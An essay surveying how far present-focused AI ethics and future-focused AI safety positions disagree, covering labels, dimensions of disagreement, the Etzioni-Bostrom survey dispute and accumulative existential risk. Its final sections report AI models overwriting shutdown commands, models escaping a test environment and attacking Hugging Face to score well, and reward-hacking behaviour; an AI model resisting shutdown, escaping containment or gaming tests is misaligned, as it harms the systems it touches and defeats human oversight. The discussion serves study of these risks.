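# How far near-term and long-term AI ethics positions really disagree

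## The two positions and the ways they can differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps judges, doctors, lenders and employers make decisions about people. Several companies are also trying to build systems that would match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. Researchers worry about both, but some think AI ethics should put the harms of existing systems first, while others would put the risks from far more capable systems first. Journalists and many of the researchers themselves describe the two groups as opposed camps. How much they actually disagree depends on what each group claims.

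### What each position claims

The present-focused position is the view that AI ethics should give priority to harms from systems in use now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, cite an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into software that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, people who hold this position usually see such a result as more than a fault in the code. They see it as a product of historical inequities, which the software then spreads more widely. This is why they call for regulation and public participation as well as better engineering.

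The future-focused position gives priority to risks from much more capable AI. Its main concern is loss of human control, and the worst outcome its defenders fear is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on this side, argues first that it is possible, in the not-too-distant future, to build a machine vastly better than any human at the abilities needed to take over the world. He then argues that unless people make sure the machine's goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put them before human welfare. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) adds that such a machine might hide its goals from the people testing it until it was strong enough not to need to.

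Both positions are about priority, so a person can hold either one and still take the other side's problems seriously. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers being replaced by smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but says that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". A view that accepts central claims of both positions is an overlapping position, which does not fit a division into two camps.

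In everyday use, "AI ethics" loosely refers to the present-focused position and "AI safety" to the future-focused one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in November 2022 that only months earlier he had thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing, but that he had since learned the communities "despise each other". Häggström, who recounts this, considers the quip exaggerated and says the fields differ mostly in emphasis.

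A good deal of AI safety research concerns ordinary AI systems. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose five problems include what happens when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Such failures can happen in hospitals today. One of Crawford and Calo's own examples is a program for predicting complications of pneumonia, which recommended that doctors send patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who had needed further care. A safety researcher could study that error as readily as an ethicist could. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines the aim of safety work as preventing harm "from immediate failures to potential existential dangers", which is broad enough to cover it.

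The name "ethics" fits no better. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary*, concern for people in the far future is itself a position in moral philosophy. Biased policing is also a matter of safety for the people it affects. Writers who use the two names tend to qualify them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them "for the sake of convenience" and notes that "AI alignment", the effort to make systems follow human values, sometimes counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat the binary as a useful assumption in practice. They defined AI ethics as the work published at two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered papers from laboratories and individual researchers. Findings about the two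 fields therefore don't necessarily apply to the two positions.

### How the split took shape

The future-focused worry is about as old as AI research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned of self-improving machines that would become far more intelligent than humans. After early forecasts of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to see talk of anything more ambitious as a risk to their reputations. Interest revived in the 2010s for two reasons. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, began to produce useful products, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a sober book about machines that surpass humans, combined with warnings from celebrities to draw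 wide attention to long-term AI.

The best-known retort came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said in an interview in early 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the fuller version, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng allowed that Mars might be overpopulated hundreds of years from now and that people might be dying there, but said it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Baum reads the remark as a claim that the worry is unimportant, which goes further than Ng did. Ng repeated the line at a conference in March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, only to sitting on one. He worried more about unemployment,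 and suggested a basic income or paying people to study. So Ng disagreed with Bostrom about how far off the danger was and whether early work could help, but he did not say that the danger would never come.

Crawford and Calo published their complaint in the journal *Nature* in October 2016. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Calo a legal scholar, and both had helped to organise the White House's workshops on AI that summer. According to the line beneath the headline, they argue that fears about the future "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". This is the distraction claim, that attention to future AI risks takes attention or resources from present harms. They spend little of the article on it. They mainly complain that hospitals and courts already use autonomous systems without an agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people.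 They discuss three existing responses: companies comply with rules and good practice, designers build the values of likely users into a product, and commentators run thought experiments, including both the machine takeover and the self-driving car that must choose whom to hit. They call all three valuable but none sufficient. They also want "social-systems analysis", which would follow a system's effects on everyone it touches, from conception to regulation, with help from law, sociology and anthropology.

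Crawford made the charge more bluntly in a 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, calling worry about existential threats "hand-wringing" and a distraction from the discrimination already being built into machine learning. That same year, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and so posed no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) treat the exchange as one side mistaking the other's view. In their reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on such risks now.

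Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides might have more common ground than they thought. His 2018 paper named them "presentists" and "futurists" and gave each a core claim. Presentists hold that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI", while futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI. As worded, these claims conflict only if attention is scarce, and Baum immediately added that some experts support both.

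Baum's groups are also wider than the present-focused and future-focused positions. Many of his presentists are engineers who want to build things that work and see the social consequences as someone else's responsibility, and some of his futurists just want to build a thinking machine. Baum thought it more useful to distinguish people who pursue AI for its own sake from people who pursue it for the benefit of society, and he found presentists and futurists in both groups. He also noted that the two sides can start from the same moral principle. The principle that all lives count equally supports opposition to racial bias and, when applied to future people, who may be far more numerous, supports giving priority to the long term. Soon afterwards, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues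 a mistake, because research directions and policies chosen now could shape what happens much later.

### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

Neither side has much reason to like these labels. Bristow and colleagues object that "near-term" is inaccurate, because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can imply that anyone who prioritizes these problems is short-sighted. "Long-term" makes its users sound farsighted, but it is probably inaccurate too, because failures to control AI systems may do significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already.

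Häggström makes the same objection from the future-focused side. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By mid-2024, he writes, estimates were often in single-digit years, and the people closest to the leading companies tended to give the shortest ones. He proposes dropping the term "long-term" because using it for something many experts expect this decade "invites confusion". A researcher who expects humans to lose control of AI within ten years can put that risk first because it threatens people alive today, without any special concern for distant generations.

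Prunkl and Whittlestone add that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate dimensions, and that time is only part of the difference. It is safer to distinguish the positions by whether they are about AI systems in use now or much more capable ones.

### Seven places where a difference can lie

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask for a shared vocabulary of disagreement that separates disputes of fact from conflicts of value, and technical negotiation from political contest. A scheme of seven kinds of disagreement, based on the distinction between genuine and apparent disagreement, partly provides one. A disagreement is genuine if it remains once both sides use words the same way and know what the other believes, and apparent if it disappears once they clear up differences in wording, mistaken attributions or confusion between separate research topics.

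| Where the difference lies | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Two people argue over whether a system is "safe", one meaning that it will not cause human extinction and the other that it will not help to jail the innocent. | Apparent |
| False beliefs about the other side | Etzioni answered Bostrom as if the argument required superhuman AI to arrive soon, which it did not. | Apparent |
| Choice of research topic | One researcher audits hiring software, another tests whether models deceive their testers, and each is glad that somebody does the other job. | Apparent |
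| Credences (the probabilities people give to claims) | One person puts the chance of humans losing control of AI at one in ten and another at one in a million. | Genuine |
| Standards of evidence (rules, stated or not, about which data and arguments may count) | One person accepts a theoretical argument about machines that nobody has built as grounds for a law, while another wants documented harm first. | Genuine |
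| Values | Two people agree on every probability, but one would spend the next grant on people whom AI harms today and the other on protecting future generations. | Genuine |
| Political trust (confidence in the motives and conduct of those with power over AI) | Two people both want strict rules for AI companies, but only one of them believes the companies' own warnings about extinction. | Genuine |

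Genuine disagreements may not be permanent, since new evidence can change credences and companies can earn or lose trust. The line between genuine disagreements and harmless differences is also blurry. A difference over research topics is harmless while each researcher thinks the other's work is worth doing, but a funder with only one grant to give has to rank the two, and that ranking depends on credences and values. We can't tell from a researcher's topic alone whether credences or values led them to it. Prunkl and Whittlestone list several reasons for working on present systems, namely the beliefs that people alive today come first, that advanced AI is far off or hard to predict, and that today's problems are as serious as any to come. Three colleagues on one project could each hold a different one of these beliefs, and only the first colleague would differ from a future-focused researcher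 mainly in values.

Similarly, there is no sharp line between distrust and false belief. A critic may wrongly assume that a particular researcher speaks for a company, and the researcher can correct that. But explanation won't remove a critic's doubt about whether the company will keep its promises.

The kinds of difference also affect one another. Bristow and colleagues consider credence in out-of-control AI arguably one of the root differences. One side thinks such systems will eventually be possible if the technology keeps developing, and the other thinks their probability in the foreseeable future is negligible, if not zero. Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values that does not depend on this credence. One side has a broadly utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future people, and the other is concerned for those who carry the heaviest burdens now. But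 the gap in credence also affects trust. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will look for another reason why people keep warning of it, and one is easy to find, since talk of extinction can bring AI companies publicity, recruits and friendlier regulation. The people giving the warnings complain that they get insults instead of the arguments they expected.

No single kind of evidence can measure all seven. Close reading can show that two authors use a word in different senses, or that one attacks a claim the other never made, but it can't show how many people share the confusion. Surveys can record the credences of thousands of people if respondents understand the question the same way, but they seldom record the reasons. In a structured exchange, opponents can correct each other's mistakes and look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what one of them believes, but few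 people take part. Publication records cover whole fields and show who works on what. But Roytburg and Miller caution that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, which is compatible with considerable intellectual exchange, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that their analysis of texts cannot fully capture what authors intend or how deeply they engage. Public conduct, such as signing or refusing to sign one of the open letters of 2023, may be the best sign of political trust, but a refusal can equally result from a low credence or an objection to one sentence in the letter.

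## What remains of the split when its terms are taken apart

Close reading is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to gather. Prunkl and Whittlestone read other researchers' published definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the two words often weren't opposites. Prunkl worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which people usually placed on the long-term side, and Whittlestone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covered a wider range of problems. They accepted that researchers had different priorities, but argued that these two words described the differences badly and that people who sorted one another into two camps misjudged what the other camp believed.

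### Four dimensions

The usual examples of near-term issues are privacy, biased algorithms, crashes of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Besides being close in time, these issues are concrete, researchers understand them fairly well, and most of them come from recent progress in machine learning. Long-term issues originally meant superintelligence, but the term later came to include anything with lasting consequences, such as the effect of advanced AI on power relations between states. Each label therefore refers to a cluster of properties, of which Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity.

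They then sort published definitions by the dimension each relies on. Besides Baum's distinction between presentists and futurists, they use a 2017 career guide to AI policy by the researcher Miles Brundage, the article by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), an essay by four legal scholars, Parson, Re and colleagues.

| Dimension | What it asks | A definition of "near-term" | A definition of "long-term" |
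|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Does the research concern current systems or much more advanced ones? | Baum: "existing and near-term AI" | Brundage: issues that arise only, or much more, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today" |
| Impacts | Do the effects come soon or far in the future? | Brundage: issues society is "grappling with today" | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: "longer-term concerns and opportunities" |
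| Certainty | Do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative? | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: "fairly clear players and parameters" | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh: concerns that are "less certain" |
| Extremity | Does the research cover harms of every size or put the largest first? | None | Parson and colleagues: "the existential risks of extreme AI advances" |

Brundage defines near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the machine is. A problem that society already has, and that better AI will make much worse, meets both definitions. Automated propaganda is probably one. Unemployment is also hard to classify. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh count wide-scale loss of jobs as a long-term issue, but Ng, the best-known critic of long-term worries, thought it deserved more attention than those worries. None of these writers defines near-term issues as the small ones,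 so a researcher who works on them has not conceded that they matter less.

Two of the four dimensions, capabilities and impacts, are about time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as two things "near-term" could mean. The other two, certainty and extremity, are better understood as motives. Ng wanted to focus on problems that people could work on productively now. The funder Open Philanthropy wrote that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. These motives conflict because the largest harms anyone can imagine are mostly harms nobody has observed. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension is "perhaps a central driver" of the divide.

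They also insist that every dimension is a spectrum. AI can become much more capable without approaching superintelligence, and its effects can arrive tomorrow, in ten years or in a century. Four research questions show how much the two labels leave out. The ratings are rough, and a specialist could dispute several.

| Research question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
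| Does a bank's software reject Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances? | Current | Immediate | High, since the bank has records | Serious for each applicant, but reversible |
| Will automated decisions about loans, jobs and bail make inequality permanent? | Current | Generations | Low | Very large |
| Could AI that runs much of a country's power grid cause a long blackout? | Somewhat beyond current | Within perhaps 15 years | Medium | Many deaths |
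| How could people keep control of a machine that outperforms them at everything? | Far beyond current | Possibly permanent | Low | Existential catastrophe |

The question about permanent inequality would normally count as near-term, because it concerns software that banks and courts already use. But it has more in common with the question about controlling a superhuman machine than with the one about the bank's records. The inequality and control questions are both speculative, with enormous stakes and effects that might never end. Someone who dismisses the control question as too speculative should be uneasy about the inequality question as well. If they aren't, they are choosing between the two on some basis other than certainty.

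Prunkl and Whittlestone do something similar with research groups, using only capabilities and impacts. They place the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI under long-term effects, across the whole range of capabilities. They place themselves under the medium- to long-term effects of systems that exist or soon will, mainly because they thought others had neglected that area. They admit that such a chart shows little about why people have their priorities, and that placing an issue on it can require answering a disputed question, such as whether advanced AI could really threaten humanity.

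### Etzioni's answer to Bostrom

Their main example of a misunderstanding is Oren Etzioni's article of September 2016 in *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main source of data on the arrival of human-level AI was a set of surveys of researchers, so he ran his own survey, asking only when superintelligence would arrive. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a record kept by the forecasting project AI Impacts, 80 people replied, or 41% of those he asked. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

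In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was close. They also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, whereas Bostrom had done so in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or extremely bad (an existential catastrophe).

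The two surveys agreed on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had also said that it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Bostrom thought the experts gave too little weight to later dates. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, and his answer was used as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Dafoe remarked that the same figures could have been given the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

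In his response, printed below theirs, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. But he maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, and said that the two sides still differed on many details. The website Inverse quotes him as saying that malevolent AI is "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years or more.

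By the end of this exchange, nobody was claiming that superintelligence was imminent or that it could never be dangerous. The two sides still disagreed about importance and tractability, the dispute that Prunkl and Whittlestone describe, and this is more than a detail. Dafoe and Russell compared the risk with climate change, which nobody would ignore merely because the worst of it is decades away. The comparison works if preparation takes decades and people can begin it early. If nobody can do useful work until they know what kind of machine they are dealing with, waiting is the sensible policy. Etzioni's survey could not settle this because it did not include a question about whether useful work can begin early.

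### Views that accept something from both sides

Separating the dimensions makes several overlapping positions easy to state. One is concern about the lasting effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that current algorithms spread could make inequality irreversible, and whether applications that depend on personal data are changing what people expect of privacy. The University of Cambridge's undated essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes how biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in much more extreme global inequality than exists now.

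Some of the agreement here may be only apparent. To a sociologist, an effect that lasts for three generations is very long-lasting. A philosopher who gives priority to the far future may be thinking of thousands or even millions of years, and it is hard to see how a biased credit score would still matter then. Some mechanism might make present harms last that long, for example if a government used surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, but the two are not worried about the same thing until someone identifies such a mechanism.

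Another overlapping position focuses on the period between the near and long term. Parson and colleagues saw a large group of researchers working on liability, bias and privacy, a smaller group working on existential risk, and "a wide gap" between them. They chose the gap because it suited their expertise and few others were working there, and they stress that they do not consider the other topics unimportant. They distinguish this middle range from the near term by scale. Present systems mostly help with decisions that some doctor, firm or court already makes. In the middle range, AI would do things that no single actor does now, such as coordinating production that markets coordinate today, or it would take over functions of legislatures and courts. The middle range differs from existential risk in that people still largely control the system's development and use. Even so, they think such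 a system could undermine democracy, and they list "robust totalitarianism" among the dangers.

The Cambridge essay puts the middle range at 5 to 15 years ahead and justifies it with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change later. Researchers who study only present systems tend to react to scandals, such as the racial bias in software that rates defendants. Those who study only human-level AI have trouble turning their conclusions into decisions anyone can take today. The hope is that problems in the middle range will be close enough to predict and distant enough to prevent.

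In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Baum uses the term "medium-term AI hypothesis" for the claim that both presentists and futurists should care about the medium term. He takes seriously the possibility that the hypothesis is false and the medium term is a "dead zone", too obscure to interest presentists and too insignificant to interest futurists. He thinks the answer depends mostly on continuity over time. For example, present autonomous weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but later ones might. People who worry about civilian deaths therefore have a reason to follow the technology, and so do people who worry about an arms race towards human-level AI.

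Baum looks at four areas and finds mixed support. It is strongest for governance institutions, because they last. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent members it acquired after the Second World War, so an international body set up for today's AI might still exist when human-level AI arrives. The prospects for cooperation between AI developers are less clear. For companies, much depends on whether research towards human-level AI earns money along the way, since profits would make the research harder to govern. Armed forces already pay some attention to human-level AI, and Baum thinks they could urge caution in peacetime, though much less so in war.

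In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh rely on less common ground than this, arguing that each side has its own reasons to use the other's work. Their point that present choices shape later outcomes gives long-termists a reason to follow short-term work, and they add that short-termists could benefit from the long-termists' forecasting and contingency planning. In technical research, Roytburg and Miller pair the ethicists' work on transparency with the safety researchers' work on interpretability, since both try to make opaque models understandable. They also pair accountability with scalable oversight, since both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems. Two funders could pay for the same interpretability project for entirely different reasons. They would disagree again as soon as they had to choose between a project that helps only with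 bias and one that helps only with superintelligence.

### How ordinary harms could add up to catastrophe

The most ambitious attempt to join the two positions concerns existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) begins with a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this contrast depends on picturing the catastrophe as one abrupt event, a view the paper calls the decisive hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, says that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Greenhouse gases build up in a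 similar way, through emissions that are trivial individually but significant in total.

In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent machine with the wrong goals gains access to nearly every important system, and each resource it acquires makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative hypothesis, there are many AI systems, none of them a threat to civilisation by itself. Each disturbs a particular part of society, and as these disturbances reinforce one another, society becomes less able to correct itself.

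Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments too busy with crises at home fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Present-focused researchers already study nearly all the elements of this story.

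Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic shows only that a shock can travel quickly, not that the damage can be permanent, and on permanence it arguably supports the objection. The second objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the world really is that complicated, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations. Until somebody runs them, the accumulative hypothesis describes a possible course of events without a probability. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. This is a modest claim, since the main illustrations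 of the decisive hypothesis are also thought experiments.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, surveillance and manipulation don't belong to a different category from existential risk, but that doesn't settle priorities. Kasirzadeh concedes that not all social harms have existential implications, so the hypothesis may offer little support to a researcher who studies one hospital's biased software. Some present-focused researchers might also dislike the reasoning because it treats an injustice as important for what it could lead to, when they consider the injustice itself reason enough to act. A future-focused researcher could accept the whole argument and still think a takeover by machines more likely. In policy, at least, the hypotheses are compatible. Kasirzadeh recommends central international controls on the most advanced systems, similar to those on nuclear weapons, together with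 separate monitors for different sectors that share what they find.

The overlapping positions take different claims from each side.

| Position | Accepted from the present-focused side | Accepted from the future-focused side |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting effects of current systems | Systems in use now cause injustice, and people should act on it | Irreversible effects deserve special weight |
| Medium-term AI | Research should stay close to technology that people can foresee | Waiting for harm to appear can be too late |
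| Links between the agendas | Privacy and bias need work now | Risks from superhuman AI merit serious study |
| Accumulative existential risk | Manipulation, surveillance and job losses are central dangers of AI | AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and preventing one should guide policy |

People who hold any of these positions accept that the AI that people are building and using now needs attention, and that harms nobody has yet seen can justify work today. They need not believe that a machine will probably seize power, but they reject the idea that either side's problems can safely wait until the other side's are solved.

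### Which dimensions still separate people

These analyses date mostly from 2019 and 2020, and Baum warned at the time that what counts as near, medium or long term would shift, as it has. AI agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work with little supervision were then well along the capabilities dimension, and by 2026 companies were selling them. These agents also blur the distinction that Parson and colleagues drew between the middle range and existential risk, because people develop and deploy an agent but it chooses many of its own steps. They had already acknowledged that the practical extent of human control might be ambiguous in particular applications.

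Dates have also become a poor guide to which AI is near-term and which is long-term. Baum defined near-term AI by whether people already knew how to build it and long-term AI by whether it matched human intelligence. He noted that if the US Air Force put current algorithms into its B-52 bombers, which it plans to fly into the 2050s, those algorithms would count as near-term AI for as long as they were in use, while a human-level system built within a few years would count as long-term.

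Etzioni's 25-year horizon ends in 2041. The forecasts of single-digit years that Häggström reported in 2024 fall well inside it, so a critic who accepts Etzioni's rule can no longer dismiss the danger as too distant and has to argue that the forecasts are wrong. Many researchers think they are, but the disagreement is now about what AI is likely to be able to do rather than how far ahead people should plan.

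Recent descriptions of the two fields rely more on certainty and extremity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that AI ethics has long dealt with injustice and "tangible AI harms", whereas AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate risks, which is a difference in certainty. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. That definition still mentions the future, but because capable systems are already in use, "catastrophic" distinguishes the field more than "future" does. Roytburg and Miller use both certainty and extremity when they summarise the distraction claim, contrasting "low-probability, high-impact" risks with "immediate, realized harms".

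*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses public debates about AI risk to find where opposing experts disagree. In its example about existential risk, which features the AI researcher Yann LeCun, one disagreement is over a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is over whether society's record of developing countermeasures to new dangers is evidence about a danger that allows no second chance. Both sides can agree on when the next model will arrive and still disagree on these two questions.

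Time still divides the two sides to some extent. *Measuring the Machine* still describes the debate in 2026 as circling endlessly between future risk and present harm. People also remain divided over the most advanced capabilities, because a machine that surpasses humans at everything is very different from an agent that sometimes ignores its instructions. But safety researchers can now run experiments on agents that people use, and some of their findings are at least as certain as predictions about how automated decisions will affect inequality. It is still uncertain whether those findings apply to much more capable machines, and people disagree about what kind of evidence could justify that inference.

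### Combining views on paper and in practice

Taking the terms apart shows that a person can consistently combine claims from both sides, but not how many people do. Baum distinguishes two versions of his own hypothesis, that presentists and futurists should find the medium term important, given their values, and that they would if they thought about it. He considers the second more important for ending the quarrel, but he leaves it untested and examines the perspectives apart from the people who hold them. Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise use their own judgement to place research groups on their chart, without asking the groups' members.

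The people who develop overlapping positions are also unrepresentative of the field. Many of them set out to bridge the divide or looked for topics that both sides had neglected. If most other researchers cared only about certainty or only about extremity, all the overlapping positions described here would still be coherent, but hardly anyone would hold them.

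## Disagreement about what counts as evidence and as a good argument

Two people can disagree about how certain a problem is because they accept different things as evidence. Certainty is one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, list such differences over evidence among the possible reasons why researchers cluster into near-term and long-term communities. They sort the reasons into epistemic, normative and pragmatic ones, and two of the epistemic reasons concern evidence.

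Disagreements about evidence can concern admissibility or interpretation. Disputes over admissibility are about which types of data and argument may count for or against a risk. Someone who rules out thought experiments won't be persuaded by a better one. In disputes over interpretation, both people accept a finding but disagree about what it shows. Stix and Maas suspect that disputes over admissibility can lead to disputes over interpretation. Someone who accepts a theory about how training shapes machines will read a small malfunction as support for the theory, while someone who distrusts such theories will see a fault to repair.

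In a footnote they call the list "only an indicative sketch" and say that interviews or surveys would improve it. They spend only a few sentences on the epistemic reasons. They want the two communities to cooperate on policy, and for that purpose they consider disagreement about what policy work can achieve today more important.

People can interpret evidence differently even when it concerns something they can count. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, so risks such as inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than a machine takeover. The group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). To show how fast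 AI is spreading, the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mislead. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that each side seems to grow more certain of its interpretation as more evidence comes out. Still, a survey of what doctors use AI for, and how often, could settle most of this particular dispute.

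### Whether present failures foreshadow later ones

No survey can settle a dispute about machines that don't exist yet. Stix and Maas ask whether the failures observed in present systems demonstrate, on a small scale, the difficulties of aligning much more capable AI with human values, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted.

A standard example of such a failure is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor comment that agents designed this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. More recent failures involve far more capable systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to shut down midway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the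 shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do well on the test. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI took several days to notice.

The best argument for extrapolating is that these failures have a common cause that persists as systems become more capable. Developers train a system by rewarding success, and it learns whatever tactics bring success, including some that the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. This led to a boat going in circles in a boat game, and to a break-in by a system that could find security holes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on the AI Futures reply, calls the attack a "textbook-perfect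 example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. Joshua Saxe, the co-founder of a security start-up, quoted in Scientific American, considers OpenAI's testing normal. He thinks the models have changed and are now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

Alexander expects AI systems to keep growing more powerful. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that people can extrapolate. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. This projection of ability is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the more able system will do.

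Failures are better evidence for a theory if people predicted them. In February, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) published a framework of warning signs in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. After the summer's incidents, their institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, compared the incidents with these warning signs in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. One of the matches is an incident in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, treated real systems as part of a hacking exercise, which the institute classes as unauthorized resource acquisition. But the institute was judging its own prediction, and so broad a category would fit many events. The people who set the exercise had also told Claude that it had no internet access, so a critic could call the incident a misunderstanding.

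The best argument against extrapolating is that nobody can predict how a behaviour will develop without knowing what produced it. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that one of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, only repeated a demand for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

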